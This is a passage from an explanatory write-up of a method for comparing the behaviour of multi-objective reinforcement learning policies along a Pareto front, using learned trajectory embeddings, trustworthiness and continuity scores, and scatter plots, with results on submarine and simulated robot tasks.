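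The analysis records 50 trajectories from each policy. A neural network called an encoder then turns each trajectory into a behaviour embedding, here a vector of three numbers that should be close to the vectors of similar trajectories. The 50 vectors are averaged to get one vector per policy.

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) developed the encoder in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where its purpose was to sort demonstrations by people or robots with different aims. Its training is contrastive, which means that it learns by comparing examples. Each trajectory passes through the network twice, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and this gives two slightly different vectors. Training pulls these two together and pushes them away from the vectors of the other trajectories in the batch. The loss for one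 of the two vectors is

−log( exp(s₀/ρ) / Σ exp(sₖ/ρ) )

where s₀ is its similarity to its twin, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The sum covers the twin and all the other vectors in the batch, and ρ is a constant, here 0.05. Suppose the twin has a similarity of 0.9 and there is only one other vector. If that vector has a similarity of 0.85, the loss is 0.31. If its similarity is 0.5, the loss is only 0.0003, so training has little reason to push it further away.

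Further terms in the loss keep the vector of a whole trajectory close to the vectors of short segments cut from it. The encoder receives no information about which trajectories came from the same policy or what return they earned. Training even pushes apart trajectories from the same policy, but they should still end up fairly close because the network produces similar outputs for similar inputs.

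The analysis must leave out the returns for this purpose. Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, train policy embeddings in which distances match differences in return, which helps them search for a policy with a desired return. But this would place policies with similar returns close together even when they behave differently, and those are the policies a designer wants to tell apart here. The differences in behaviour would not vanish completely, because a second network must also be able to reproduce each policy's actions from its embedding.

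Averaging the 50 vectors can hide behaviour. A policy that passes an obstacle on the left in half its runs and on the right in the other half has an average vector between the two, perhaps close to that of a policy that does neither. The spread of the 50 vectors would reveal this.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

Mone and colleagues then check whether policies that are neighbours on the Pareto front are also neighbours in behaviour. They use two measures from research on drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Both have the form

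Q(X → Y) = 1 − 2 / (N·k·(2N − 3k − 1)) · Σ (rank in X − k)

N is the number of policies, and k is the number of nearest neighbours to check for each. The sum includes policy j for policy i if j is one of i's k nearest neighbours in Y but not in X. Its rank is its place in the list of i's neighbours in X, starting at 1 for the nearest. The two measures are

trustworthiness = Q(Pareto front → behaviour)

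continuity = Q(behaviour → Pareto front)

Trustworthiness falls when policies that behave alike have very different returns, and continuity falls when policies with similar returns behave differently. The second case could mislead a user choosing a policy from the front.

In a small invented example of the calculation, five robots pass an obstacle, and the only behaviour considered is how far to the side they pass, with negative numbers for the left. Each robot has a position along the Pareto front, and k is 1.

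| Robot | Position on the front | Sideways position | Nearest on the front, and its rank in behaviour | Nearest in behaviour, and its rank on the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.0 m | robot 2, rank 3 | robot 3, rank 2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 m | robot 1, rank 2 | robot 4, rank 3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | −1.2 m | robot 2, rank 3 | robot 1, rank 3 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 m | robot 3, rank 3 | robot 2, rank 3 |
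| 5 | 4.6 | −1.5 m | robot 4, rank 4 | robot 3, rank 2 |

The factor in front of the sum is 2 / (5 × 1 × 6) = 1/15. Subtracting 1 from each rank in the fourth column gives 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10, so continuity is 1 − 10/15 = 0.33. Doing the same with the last column gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8, so trustworthiness is 1 − 8/15 = 0.47. Both measures would be 1 if the sideways position had risen steadily along the front in the same proportions.

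Both measures would average about 0.5 if behaviour were unrelated to the returns, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The five robots score below 0.5 because they alternate between left and right along the Pareto front.

Both measures use ranks, so they don't reflect how large a difference is. Mone and colleagues therefore add a scatter plot. They order the policies by starting at one end of the front and moving each time to the nearest policy not yet visited. Each point represents two consecutive policies, with the distance between their returns on the horizontal axis and the distance between their behaviour vectors on the vertical axis.

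Points near the diagonal are pairs of policies whose differences in behaviour roughly match their differences in returns. A point at the lower right usually indicates a gap in the front. A point at the upper left is a pair with similar returns but very different behaviour, and the method flags such pairs for a person to inspect.

### What the method found

Mone and colleagues tested the method on the two submarine tasks and two simulated robots. HalfCheetah had two objectives, speed and small actions, and training produced 80 policies. The one-legged Hopper had three, forward progress, jump height and small actions, and training produced 160 policies. For the submarine, they also described behaviour by hand with two numbers, the net moves to the right and the moves down. The scores use k = 2.

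| Task | Description of behaviour | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-Right treasure | by hand | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left-Right treasure | learned | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Smooth treasure | by hand | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smooth treasure | learned | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | learned | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper | learned | 0.945 | 0.951 |

The submarine results show that the encoder can recover a known difference in behaviour without labels for it. In the Left-Right task, its vectors formed separate groups for left and right. The scores of about 0.5 mean that position on the Pareto front predicted which policies behave alike no better than chance. The scatter plot for this task showed two policies that were very close together on the front but far apart in behaviour.

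For the two robots, scores near 1 suggest that policies with similar returns generally move in similar ways. But four pairs of Hopper policies identified from the scatter plot moved in visibly different ways. Policy 50 lunged forward with large actions, while policy 51 stayed more upright and used smaller, smoother ones. Policy 83 made aggressive jumps and often lost its balance, while policy 84 moved more carefully. Policy 117 jumped high and then fell forwards, while policy 116 advanced cautiously.

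The overall scores stay high because a few odd pairs hardly affect them. With 160 policies and k = 2, the factor in front of the sum is 1/50,080. Suppose two policies are nearest neighbours on the front, but each is the furthest from the other in behaviour, at rank 159. Together they add 2 × 157 = 314 to the sum, which lowers continuity by only 0.006. A user choosing between those two policies could not tell from a score of 0.994 that they behave so differently. Continuity and trustworthiness therefore have the same weakness as an average return, and the scatter plot is more useful for choosing a policy.

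Hopper's difference in action size is puzzling because small actions were one of its three objectives, so two policies that differ this much in their actions should also differ in that objective. The objectives' units may explain this. Suppose two policies have returns of (300, 200, −5) and (300, 200, −10). The second has twice the action penalty, but the distance between them is only 5, which is small on a front that spans hundreds of points. If this happened with Hopper, splitting the return by objective would already have revealed part of the difference. Rescaling the objectives before measuring distances would also help.

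### How far to trust the flagged pairs

The encoder sometimes indicates differences where there are none. In the Smooth task, every step along the front changes the hand-made description by the same amount, so all the points in the scatter plot should coincide, but with the learned vectors the distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. The distances for HalfCheetah ranged only from 0 to about 0.3, and when Mone and colleagues watched policies 12 and 13, the pair they had selected, they could not easily see a difference. Distances from separately trained encoders are not strictly comparable, but the difference measured for this pair may well be spurious.

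The choice of encoder also affects which pairs stand out. When Mone and colleagues tried two simpler networks, the overall scores for the robots hardly changed, but the distances in the scatter plots were less stable. They chose their encoder's settings by hand, including the length of the vector, which they kept to three numbers so that distances would remain meaningful. Three numbers may be too few to describe the gait of a robot with many joints. For the robots, they also capped trajectories in the encoder at a length of 100, so the method could miss differences that appear late in a long episode.

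The policies for each robot came from a single reinforcement learning run. Mone and colleagues trained the encoder with five seeds, but another reinforcement learning run would have produced different policies and a different front. The results therefore can't show how often such pairs occur. Nor can they show that the small change in objective weights made policy 50 lunge and policy 51 stay upright, because policies trained with identical rewards can learn different gaits by chance.

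The scatter plot also covers only pairs of consecutive policies, which for Hopper is 159 of the 12,720 possible pairs. Consecutive policies are usually the closest ones when there are two objectives, but with three the front is a surface, and a single path through it leaves many close neighbours uncompared. A designer could instead plot each policy against its few nearest neighbours.

Mone and colleagues confirmed the differences by watching five episodes per policy, but their descriptions show that this method is imprecise. In the main account, they describe policy 50 as lunging forward with its torso, while in an appendix table they describe it as rigid, with a straight body and a leg that rarely bends. Both descriptions may be accurate, but another viewer might not recognise the policy from either. The researchers also knew which pairs the method had flagged. A stronger test would mix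 flagged pairs with ordinary ones and ask people who don't know which is which to rate how different the two policies in each pair look. Measuring torso angle, action size and falls would make the comparison more precise.

A real difference in behaviour may not matter. For example, whether a submarine goes left or right is irrelevant in open water but crucial near a hostile border, and the trajectories don't distinguish the two situations. Mone and colleagues leave users to judge whether a difference matters. They suggest that a flagged pair can help people discover a preference they had not thought to state, such as smooth movement, and add it to the objectives.

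The method also can't reveal a fault that all the policies share, because it only compares them with one another. If every policy in a set passes very close to obstacles, the scatter plot shows nothing unusual, but measuring clearance would reveal the problem.
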